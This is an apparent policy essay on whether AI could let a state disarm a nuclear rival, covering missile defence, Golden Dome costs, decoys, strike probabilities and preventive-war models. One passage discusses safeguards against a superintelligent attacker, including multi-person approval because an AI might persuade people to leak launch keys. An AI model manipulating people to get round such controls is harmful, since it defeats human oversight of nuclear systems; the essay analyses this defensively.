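AI could help by shortening the time before an interceptor is launched. The panel allows 30 seconds to detect a Hwasong-18 and another 15 to work out where to aim. If better software cut those 15 seconds to five, each interceptor could reach about 10% further, and the number needed would fall by roughly a sixth. Letting the software decide whether to fire would reduce the number much more, since allowing 30 seconds for a human decision adds 2,000 interceptors to the number needed against a single missile. A mistake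 would be less serious than a mistaken automatic nuclear launch, though the system might shoot down a harmless space rocket during a crisis. AI could also match interceptors to missiles when many take off at once, and help engineers design lighter and faster interceptors.

The timing of the retaliation also matters. After some interceptors have fired, others take about 200 seconds to move into their places. A constellation built to stop one missile could therefore stop several if they took off more than 200 seconds apart, as they might if crews received their orders at different times. If a submarine fired all its missiles in quick succession, all the interceptors needed to stop them would have to be within reach at once. The victim could also use anti-satellite weapons to open a gap in the constellation before launching its missiles.

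### Telling warheads from decoys

After the engines stop, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This midcourse phase gives the defender time to track them and perhaps to shoot more than once. The 44 American interceptors are meant to work during this phase.

Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, as do pieces of the rocket. A defender that cannot tell them apart has to shoot at all of them. Suppose 20 warheads arrive with 80 convincing decoys. If 44 interceptors that never missed each destroyed one object chosen at random, they would destroy about nine warheads.

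AI could probably help most in this phase. Software could compare how each object spins, reflects radar and gives off heat, combine measurements from several sensors, and rank the objects by how likely each is to be a warhead. But it would need realistic training examples, and a rival has good reason to hide its best decoys until a war. The rival can also make its warheads look like decoys, and software cannot find a difference that the sensors did not record.

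A nuclear explosion in space could also blind the radars and infrared sensors. The victim might set one off deliberately, or an interceptor might cause one by hitting a warhead designed to explode when struck.

### The last minute

The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance separates light decoys from warheads, but only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor therefore has to be based very close to the place it defends, and can protect a city or a command post but not a whole country.

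AI could improve an interceptor's steering against a manoeuvring warhead, and might let one radar follow more targets. It could do little about the interceptor's short range, so an enemy with only five warheads left could aim them at cities without terminal defences.

The panel expects American defences against intercontinental missiles to remain weak for the next 15 years, even against North Korea. It did not assess defences against Russia or China, whose missiles are more numerous and sophisticated. It also did not consider a first strike that had already destroyed most of an arsenal. Such a strike would leave fewer missiles to intercept, but decoys and timing would still be problems for the defence.

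### The Golden Dome programme

President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now known as Golden Dome, in January 2025. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates that it will cost about $185 billion through 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system broadly matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

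Interceptors in space account for about 60% of the CBO figure. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO design would keep 7,800 of them in orbit to engage ten missiles at once. Firing two at each missile would use 20, or one in every 390. Each interceptor would cost about $22 million and stay in orbit for about five years before atmospheric drag brought it down. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would therefore take about 30,000.

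Guetlein has dismissed estimates above $1 trillion. *Golden Dome Defense Cost Projected at $185 Billion* (Mishler, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're not estimating what I'm building." The $185 billion projection and the CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate cover different periods and probably different systems, so they do not contradict each other. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the space-based interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that these interceptors might not be in the final design. He has named AI as one possible way to make them cheaper and more effective.

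The official schedule calls for the programme, by 2028, to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders, mostly by connecting equipment the military already owns. By 2035, it is supposed to add technology that is not ready yet, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The American Physical Society panel reports wide agreement that lasers able to disable an intercontinental missile during its boost phase will not be feasible before about 2040, the end of the panel's 15-year horizon.

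Golden Dome's first large tests focused on software, checking command and control and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In December 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the programme had also carried out a live-fire test, but he gave no details, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. The US Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to 12 companies for work on space-based interceptors and hopes to test one for the first time in 2028. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the head of the programme warned that Golden Dome would probably end if Congress did not approve additional funding.

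China may already have tested such a weapon. Unnamed sources cited in The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) said that in October 2026 China tried to hit a missile launched from Earth with a projectile fired from a satellite. Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit the missile. Even a successful test would show only that one interceptor worked when it was in the right place.

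### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten, and the side building missiles can make defence unaffordable for the other.

Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this if a state with a large lead automated its engineering while its rival still paid people to do it. In his example, an interceptor falls in price to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, a ratio of 0.1, so the defender could cheaply counter every missile its rival added. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike.

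His example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. If the defender then had to fire two interceptors at each missile, or waste some on decoys, it would still spend more than its rival.

The accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly suggest that even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve, and they do not support a hundredfold one. Production took roughly a third to a half of their spending, so even if AI did everything else for free, production costs would have to fall by 97% or 98% for a hundredfold fall overall. They would probably have to fall further for interceptors built by the tens of thousands, because production would make up more of the total cost.

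Pimpale also cites a 2021 index that places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, around the same level as real estate. The index measures how closely an industry's work matches what AI can do, not how much cheaper AI would make its products.

For interceptors in space, the starting ratio is also much worse than ten. The American Physical Society panel estimates that a rival could add a missile for about $20 million, and that the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. But there are several ways to bring that down:

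- **Mass production.** SpaceX planned to build and launch 12,000 Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million a tonne, less than a tenth of the cost the panel used for interceptors. At that price, the ratio would be about 100.
- **AI.** A further tenfold saving would reduce the ratio to about ten.
- **A first strike.** If the attacker could destroy 90% of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival would have to buy ten more for each extra one that survived. The ratio would then be about one.

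On these assumptions, the defender could roughly keep up with the rival's extra missiles, so Pimpale's idea is not absurd. But the savings from AI and mass production probably overlap, since both come partly from lower engineering costs per unit. The panel also warns that cheap commercial hardware is often less reliable, which may be unacceptable in a system that must almost never fail. The rival would also put its extra missiles where they were most likely to survive, such as on submarines.

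### Launch, materials, time and the rival's own AI

Pimpale says little about how a state would launch tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, but this may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The panel assumes that each interceptor and its supporting equipment would weigh about 600 kg, so 36,000 of them would weigh 21,600 tonnes. SpaceX's Starship rocket could lift that in 216 flights if it carries 100 tonnes per flight as planned, and replacing the interceptors every five years would take about 43 flights a year. In the CBO estimate, launch accounts for less than 5% of the cost of the interceptors in space.

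Making the hardware could be harder, since each interceptor needs a rocket motor, propellant and sensors. The Next Generation Interceptor, which Lockheed Martin is developing to hit intercontinental missiles, was 18 months late because of motor problems (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). AI might have found the problems sooner, but engineers would still have had to make and test new motors.

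The mid-2030s is also when Pimpale expects the savings, but the panel expects a system of interceptors in space to take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long again to improve significantly. If a state waited for the savings before starting, it would not complete the system until the mid-2040s at today's pace. AI might halve the time needed, but the rival would still have years to respond.

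Pimpale's calculation also depends on the rival's costs staying the same. If AI made interceptors ten times cheaper but also halved the price of the rival's missiles, the ratio in his example would be two rather than one. The rival has the easier engineering task, so it would not need to match the leader's AI. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures to interceptors in space.

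### Weapons that avoid missile defence

A state can also retaliate with weapons that interceptors were not designed to stop. Russia is developing two such weapons, which President Putin has presented as answers to American missile defence. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that flies low and has enough range to approach from an unexpected direction. Neither passes through space, so ballistic missile defences could not intercept them there.

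Russia announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. It said Burevestnik had flown about 14,000 km in about 15 hours and Poseidon had run on its reactor after leaving a submarine. Neither was known to be in regular service at the end of that year.

Burevestnik flies at about 930 km an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. Fighter aircraft could shoot it down if they found it, and none of the roughly 30 cruise missiles that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024 got through. Its low speed matters less for retaliation than for a first strike, since cities cannot move. But a defender that saw the launch would have hours to search, and AI could help it distinguish a low-flying missile from other radar echoes.

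Hypersonic glide vehicles are closer to widespread use than more exotic weapons. They fly too low for most midcourse interceptors, although an interceptor in space might hit the rocket that launches them. A state could also fire short-range missiles from ships near an enemy's coast, or send a warhead on a partial orbit of the Earth so that it arrives from an unexpected direction. In 2021 China reportedly tested a glide vehicle on an orbital path.

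A rival with several types of these weapons would force the defender to build a separate defence against each type. But the weapons would still have to survive the first strike. Poseidon depends on the submarine that carries it, and Burevestnik on launchers that an attacker might find and destroy.

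## Whether the parts add up to a strike that leaves no retaliation

An attacker might sink most of a rival's submarines, find most of its mobile launchers and destroy most of its silos, yet still suffer devastating retaliation from the weapons it missed. Whether a strike could disarm a nuclear power depends on how the chances of destroying each type of weapon combine.

### A combined calculation

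Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea, 100 mobile launchers and 300 silos. Suppose also that the attacker is better at destroying each of these than public evidence suggests any state is today, and that each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Target | Number | Chance of destroying each | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | 6 | 95% | 0.3 | 74% |
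| Mobile launchers | 100 | 98% | 2 | 13% |
| Silos | 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| Whole force | 406 | – | 5.3 | 0.5% |

The attacker would destroy almost 99% of the force on average, but would have less than a one in 200 chance of destroying all of it. For a 90% chance of destroying all of it, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.97% against each target, or about one failure in 3,850 attacks.

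Each silo is easier to destroy than any other target, but silos are the most likely to leave a survivor because there are so many of them. Submarines are the most dangerous targets to miss. If each submarine carries 80 warheads and every other missile carries one, submarines account for 24 of the 29 warheads that survive on average. The attacker would sink all six submarines about three times in four, but the rest of the time at least 80 warheads would remain at sea.

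Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's chances. If the attacker could also intercept 90% of the warheads fired in retaliation, again independently, the chance that none landed would rise from 0.5% to about 45%. With 99% interception it would be about 80%. Several imperfect capabilities combined can therefore give the attacker much better odds than any one of them alone. But the American Physical Society panel expects American defences to stay weak for 15 years, even against North Korea, and an 80% chance of escaping retaliation still leaves a one-in-five chance of at least one nuclear explosion on the attacker's own territory.

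### Shared failures and timing

The real chances of destroying each weapon would not be independent. Suppose instead that each type of weapon survives or is destroyed as a group, so that the attacker destroys all six submarines 95% of the time and none 5% of the time, and likewise for the launchers and silos. The average number of survivors is still 5.3, but the chance of total success, before any missile defence, rises from 0.5% to 92% (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99). The failures would be far worse, however, because one time in 20 all six submarines would survive with 480 warheads.

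A real strike would fall between these extremes, so a leader could not work out the chance of total success from the average number of survivors alone.

The strike would also have to hit everything at almost the same time, before the victim could launch its silo-based missiles on warning. If the victim had a 20% chance of launching them in time, the chance of destroying the whole force could not exceed 80%.

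An attacker could try to shorten the victim's warning time or slow its response. Pimpale writes that submarine-launched missiles on a low, flat trajectory could cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, suggests attacking the victim's leaders and communications to delay decisions for minutes or hours while the attacker hunts the remaining weapons. The delay would make exact timing less important, but the attack on leaders and communications would also have to succeed.

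### Doubt about the plan itself

Any calculated chance of success depends on a model of the rival's forces, and the model may be wrong. If m is the chance that the model is sound, s is the chance of success if it is sound, and w is the chance if it is not, then the overall chance is:

P = ms + (1 − m)w

Suppose planners calculate a 99% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that they have missed something important, such as a hidden base, in which case the strike would almost certainly fail. The overall chance of success is then about 89%. Better weapons could raise it to about 90% at most. To raise it further, the attacker would need better reasons to believe that the planners had missed nothing important.

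In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon thinks those reasons would be very hard to get. A disarming strike is a one-off operation with thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. He contrasts it with a national air traffic system, which is also complex but runs every day. He does not see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

An attacker would need about 10,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a method worked at least 99.97% of the time.

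Fearon's argument is more convincing about the whole operation than about its parts. An attacker can test its missiles at home, and can send attack submarines to check whether its AI has correctly located a rival's submarines. Years of correct predictions would justify a good deal of confidence, but they would not show how the rival would hide its forces in a crisis, when it might use tactics and decoys it had kept secret.

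Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The system would also have to be certain that it had detected every attempt to deceive it. The president might well doubt these claims while deciding whether to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on them.

### Whether computers can make sense of the evidence

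Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a more fundamental objection in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He argues that more sensors and faster computers cannot be counted on to "lift the fog of war". Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in a review of the same title.

The data may be unreliable, because a sensor may be faulty or an enemy may have planted false information. Analysts need a theory of which data to ignore, and they can't get it just by collecting more data of the same uncertain quality. Geist told an interviewer that you can't "make up for knowledge you don't have just by buying a bigger computer", according to the American public radio station KBIA (2023).

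The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the computing needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a satellite, a drone and a radio receiver each report ten vehicles in the same district, and analysts want to know which reports describe the same vehicle. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the satellite's reports with the drone's, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three sets. With 20 vehicles, the number of ways to match all three has 37 digits. More data can rule out mistaken interpretations, but Geist argues that the computing needed to process it grows faster than anyone can supply.

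Fearon reads Geist as claiming that AI certainly could not combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike, perhaps not even with quantum computers. Winter-Levy accepts that the problems are very hard, but told 80,000 Hours he was not sure he would go that far.

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues against such claims in general, on the grounds that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern methods that must solve every possible version of a problem exactly. In the vehicle example, software doesn't have to check trillions of matches, because it can immediately reject any that would require a truck to travel 100 km in a minute. Air traffic systems routinely combine reports from several radars.

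Lin similarly argues that Geist's result applies to the worst possible battlefield, and that a commander may only face easier ones. An approximate answer also takes much less computing than the best one, though it depends on simplifying assumptions that may be wrong.

Both replies are weaker for a disarming strike than for ordinary war. The rival can make the problem harder, for example by sending out decoys that travel with real launchers and then separate. Approximate answers may also not be good enough, because software that located 97 of 100 launchers would be excellent in a conventional campaign but would leave the rival with three nuclear missiles.

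Worst-case results therefore do not prove that a disarming strike is impossible. Geist's point about unreliable data is stronger, because no amount of computing can distinguish a launcher from a decoy that looks identical to every sensor. The attacker could respond with a new kind of sensor. But Lin thinks the defender has the advantage, because it knows its own forces and can test its countermeasures on them in private. For this reason, Geist expects AI to be most useful to the defender.

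### What superintelligence could not do

In a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, Geist and Alvin Moon look for limits that would apply to any AI system. Fearon cites it for its discussion of computational complexity and the laws of physics. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on earlier RAND work on such limits to ask how people could protect a system from a superintelligent attacker. One of their examples is a one-time pad, a random key that two people share in advance and use only once. As long as the key stays secret, even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot decipher their message.

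Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that perfect protection is possible. A one-time pad would stop an attacker from reading a launch order, but preventing the attacker from altering or forging one would take a separate authentication code. The attacker might still jam the signal or persuade someone to reveal the key. To counter persuasion, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve an action, since each additional person the AI has to win over might report the attempt.

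Fearon adds that if a missile crew chooses its route by flipping a coin, a superintelligent system cannot predict where it will go, because it lacks the information it would need. But a drone overhead could still watch which way the launcher turned.

These limits hold however intelligent the attacker is, but each protects only one part of a deterrent, and none guarantees that a submarine will stay hidden.

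Fearon also objects that arguments about superintelligence resemble Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI builds a perfect missile defence, a rival could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country. Someone can then suppose that AI would detect all the smugglers, to which Fearon replies, "That would really be something." He is right that this kind of argument can never end. But it is fair to ask both sides for a specific mechanism, and the rival's countermeasures also take time and money.

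### A lead that grows faster than the countermeasures

The case against a disarming strike depends heavily on the rival having time to respond. Aschenbrenner argues in the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive military advantage, because a billion superintelligent scientists and rapidly multiplying robot factories would leave other armed forces hopelessly outclassed within years.

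*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* supports this with a comparison to the Cold War, when missiles, multiple warheads and submarines arrived slowly enough for both superpowers to adapt. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces. The essay predicts that AI will produce leaps of this size.

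Winter-Levy described the problem to 80,000 Hours as a race between how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes first, the state will be vulnerable until it adapts. Suppose an attacker makes a breakthrough and needs two years to build the equipment. The rival notices after six months and needs three years to respond, so it is vulnerable for a year and a half. If it could respond within 18 months of noticing, for instance with decoys and tunnels, there would be no period of vulnerability.

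Better software could give a state a temporary advantage more quickly than new hardware could. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not know if a state found a much better way to analyse the intelligence it already collects, but would probably notice if it filled the ocean with sensors or put thousands of interceptors into orbit. A secret improvement in tracking mobile launchers is therefore one of the more plausible ways for a rapid lead to matter, although the state would still have to find its rivals' submarines.

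The attacker would have to adapt too. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to test a new capability and change their doctrine than AI takes to invent it, especially when a mistake could provoke a nuclear attack. A one-year advantage would be of little use to a state that needed two years to trust its own system.

AI could also invent a weapon that nobody has foreseen. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Analysis of today's sensors and missiles cannot rule out a similar surprise.

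In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) take seriously the possibility that AGI could enable a strike that prevents retaliation, but they remain unsure. AGI might give a country tens of millions of scientists as good as Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos during the war. But nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards, and the first ones contained no computers. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake about AI is underrating it, and the second most common is assuming that a powerful AI could do anything.

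An unforeseen invention could also help the side that is hiding. The possibility of such inventions is a reason to doubt long-term forecasts, including Stefanick's about submarines, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike will become possible by any particular date.

### Coercion without a strike

A state might benefit from being able to disarm its rival, even if it never did so. Pimpale argues that a country able to strike without suffering retaliation could credibly threaten to win almost any war, which would give it enormous leverage. The country would only have to make its rival's leaders fear that the strike might work, even if success was uncertain.

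But the state making the threat would share that uncertainty. If both sides thought the strike had a 70% chance of success, the rival would have good reason to be afraid, but the attacker would face a 30% chance of nuclear retaliation. The rival might therefore give way only on minor issues.

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union or dictate terms to it. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly. Winter-Levy gives several reasons for American restraint, including a belief that the public would not accept a preemptive nuclear strike. The comparison is imperfect because early American bombs were few and had to be delivered by bombers, but it shows that a one-sided ability to use nuclear weapons need not bring political control.

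*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower approach called salami-slicing, in which the leading state makes a series of demands that are each too small to justify nuclear war. That state might build overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan, persuade China's elite that a war would be unwinnable, and secretly sabotage Chinese industry. The main difficulty, also noted in the essay, is that nobody knows in advance which demand will be too much. A leader might accept serious losses and then react violently to a minor insult.

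This approach could weaken a nuclear state without disarming it. Goldstein and Salib similarly expect a state with AGI to win more proxy wars against a nuclear rival, because nuclear threats are not credible when little is at stake. But they think the country that lost the race to AGI could still deter an invasion as long as its nuclear forces remained intact.

### Which arsenals are most exposed

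An advance that threatened one country's deterrent could leave another's almost unaffected.

| State | Forces an attacker must destroy | Main protection | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Mobile missiles | Tunnels and undisclosed bases | Small territory, weak air defences, about 60 warheads |
| Pakistan | Mobile missiles and aircraft | Mobility and dispersal | No missile submarine in service, fairly small territory |
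| Britain | One submarine at sea, three others | Silence and a large ocean | Everything depends on the boat at sea |
| France | At least one submarine at sea, others in port, aircraft | Silence, plus a separate air force | Few boats and few air bases |
| China | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers | Size, numbers and its own advanced AI | Many warheads in storage in peacetime |
| Russia | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers | Numbers and variety | Weaker AI industry |

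*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even with a large lead in AI, because China could use its own AI to improve its forces. The paper describes Russia as more vulnerable in the long run because, despite its large arsenal, it has almost no ability to compete in AI. It predicts that Russia will decline economically and perhaps collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, without losing a nuclear war. That forecast is about Russia's influence more than its missiles, which would still work. Russia can also run capable Chinese models that anyone can download.

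The essay treats the remaining nuclear powers as a group that is much easier to disarm. This is reasonable for North Korea and Pakistan, whose deterrents would weaken if mobile launchers became easy to find. It is less convincing for Britain and France. Their arsenals are small, but an attacker would have to find their submarines at sea, which is the hardest search problem. If it could, they would have too few boats on patrol for numbers to offer much protection. An attacker with a 95% chance of sinking any given submarine would have a 95% chance of sinking the only British boat on patrol, compared with a 74% chance of sinking all six in the invented force. It would also have to consider how the United States, an ally of both countries, would respond.

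The retaliation Pakistan could threaten depends on who attacks it. Its nuclear forces are meant mainly to deter India, and its missiles in service cannot reach the United States. An American attacker would worry about retaliation against US forces and partners in the region, while India would worry about its own cities.

An AI lead would also help some attackers more than others. China has about 620 warheads. The United States keeps missiles in 400 silos, and attacking each silo with two warheads would take 800. China would have to build many more weapons before it could attempt a disarming strike, even if its AI could locate every American submarine.

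### How many surviving weapons still deter

Winter-Levy describes a long-running disagreement about partial success. Most academics who study deterrence think destroying 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also think the ability to limit damage makes American threats more credible.

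McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that real leaders would regard any decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. His argument is persuasive when the alternative to striking first is peace, but less so if a leader thinks the rival is about to attack.

Suppose a rival's first strike would land 300 warheads on a country, but only five would land if the country struck first. A leader who cared only about the average number of warheads landing would prefer to strike first if the chance of an imminent attack were above one in 60 (5/300). Few leaders would put the chance that high in peacetime, but some might during a severe crisis. Real leaders would also worry about starting a nuclear war themselves and about the possibility that far more than five warheads would survive.

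Fearon doubts that many leaders would think a premeditated strike was worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Some governments might need less certainty than others before striking. The author's reply to a reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms about the sacrifices involved, and that leaders who no longer needed human workers might take greater risks with their citizens' lives.

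### The nuclear taboo and harm to the attacker

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One explanation is the nuclear taboo, a widespread belief that using these weapons is morally unacceptable. Pimpale thinks AI could weaken this taboo. He suggests that a counterforce strike with more accurate missiles and smaller warheads might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, a death toll he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start.

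That estimate holds only if nearly everything goes well. If a strike used 700 warheads and killed 50,000 people, each warhead would kill about 70 on average, so almost all the targets would have to be far from towns. The nuclear taboo also concerns the type of weapon, not only the number of deaths. A state that could destroy the same targets with conventional weapons could more easily avoid breaking it.

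An attacker could also harm itself or its allies. Explosions at ground level produce the most fallout, and the wind can carry it across borders. An attack on North Korea could contaminate South Korea or Japan, for example.

Cities set on fire by nuclear explosions would also send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight and reduce harvests worldwide, including in the attacker's own country. Goldstein and Salib call this nuclear winter irreversible, but in most climate models the soot clears over roughly a decade. Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to have this effect.

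Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could exploit this danger by threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent. But the soot would come mainly from burning cities, so explosions in a remote area would probably cool the climate much less than explosions in urban areas, as would a strike on remote silos with small warheads. The risk of cooling is therefore a stronger deterrent to a strike that is likely to provoke retaliation against cities than to one the attacker expects to succeed completely.

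## How the prospect of losing a deterrent changes states' behaviour

A state that wrongly believes its rival can disarm it may act just as dangerously as one that is right. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), an early RAND study, made this point based on three workshops in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security. The participants disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's nuclear forces by 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included an expert on AI-generated fakes, thought states could fool the tracking software.

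Geist and Lohn argue that whether a tracking system works matters less than it seems, because it only has to look effective to be destabilising. They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. One reason may be that a rival facing an unfinished system still has a deterrent to lose and time to act.

A state facing the loss of its deterrent could launch a pre-emptive attack or a preventive war. It pre-empts when it attacks because it thinks its opponent is about to. It fights a preventive war when it expects no immediate attack but thinks it will be in a worse position later. Pre-emption is a danger in a crisis lasting hours or days, while the pressure for preventive war can build over years.

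### Fear of a surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other will.

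Schelling gives peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Peace is the best outcome for both. But each side knows there is some chance, P, that the other will attack anyway, through error or irrationality. If h is the value of a successful surprise attack, and −h the value of suffering one, it is better to wait only if:

P < 1 − h

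With h at 0.5, a state should wait as long as it puts the chance of an attack below 50%. If technology raised h to 0.9 by making surprise much more effective, that limit would fall to 10%. Leaders have to estimate h, so believing that AI has made surprise more effective lowers the limit just as much when the belief is false.

Schelling also found that small fears do not feed on each other if both sides calculate coolly and know the same probabilities. If the danger is above the limit for at least one side, both attack; otherwise neither does. Fear compounds only when people act out of nervousness, so that a rise in one side's chance of attacking raises the other's. If each side had a 2% chance of attacking by mistake, and added half of whatever chance it saw in the other, both would end up at 4%. If they added nine-tenths, both would reach 20%.

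A state can make itself safer by reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack on its rival. Schelling thought it could even be worth paying to improve the rival's warning system.

### When a declining state might fight

War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon argues that one reason they sometimes fail is that nobody will be able to enforce a rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength, even if the promise is sincere.

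Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive war, in pre-emptive attacks, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. Taiwan may be a modern example, since its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The condition for preventive war follows from comparing a war now with a settlement later. Let p₁ be the share of the stakes that the declining state would expect to win by fighting now, and p₂ the share it would expect to win by fighting later. War would cost it c₁ and its rival c₂, also as shares of what is at stake. Fighting now is worth p₁ − c₁. Later, the rival would concede at most p₂ + c₂, because it would rather fight than give up more. The declining state may therefore choose war now if:

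p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

In other words, it may fight if its expected loss of bargaining power exceeds both sides' costs of war combined.

The numbers in the table are invented. In a conventional war, each side's losses equal 10% of what is at stake, and in a nuclear war they equal 500%. In the first three rows, the declining state's expected share falls from 60% to 30%. In the last row it falls to 5%, and the rival's losses in a later war would be only 5%, because the declining state could no longer retaliate.

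| Situation | Value of fighting now | Best settlement later | Does fighting now pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war, no nuclear risk | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| Certain nuclear war | −440% | 100% | No |
| 5% risk of nuclear war, both deterrents secure | 25% | 65% | No |
| 5% risk of nuclear war now, deterrent about to fail | 25% | 10% | Yes |

Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war because a nuclear war could do a state many times more harm than losing everything at stake. They also make decline less frightening. A state with a secure deterrent can expect a tolerable settlement even after its rival overtakes it, because the rival still has to fear retaliation.

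Both effects weaken if the state expects to lose its deterrent. In this example, a state with a secure deterrent would fight only if the risk of nuclear war were below 1%. A state that expected its deterrent to fail would accept a risk of up to 8%, even if that expectation was wrong.

The calculation leaves out some ways to avoid war. The rising state could immediately hand over something valuable that it could not easily take back. It also has good reason to keep the peace while its power grows, though *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that weak but rising states have sometimes gone to war, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War.

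### Would a state fight over a rival's AI?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme to protect their nuclear deterrents. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

Rendall and colleagues still take the danger seriously. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might run a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A crisis over Taiwan could also become more dangerous, because each side would be thinking about chips as well as territory.

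In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war most plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. This is the commitment problem that Fearon describes. Two rival states could in principle negotiate over AI before one of them gained such a lead, but either might doubt that the other would keep the agreement, particularly if a breach would be hard to detect.

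### How a threatened state could respond

The most familiar response is to build more warheads. If an attack would destroy 90% of a state's missiles, a state with 100 would have ten left for retaliation, while a state with 1,000 would have 100. Schelling noted that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual case for disarmament, because a low limit on missiles may make a first strike easier.

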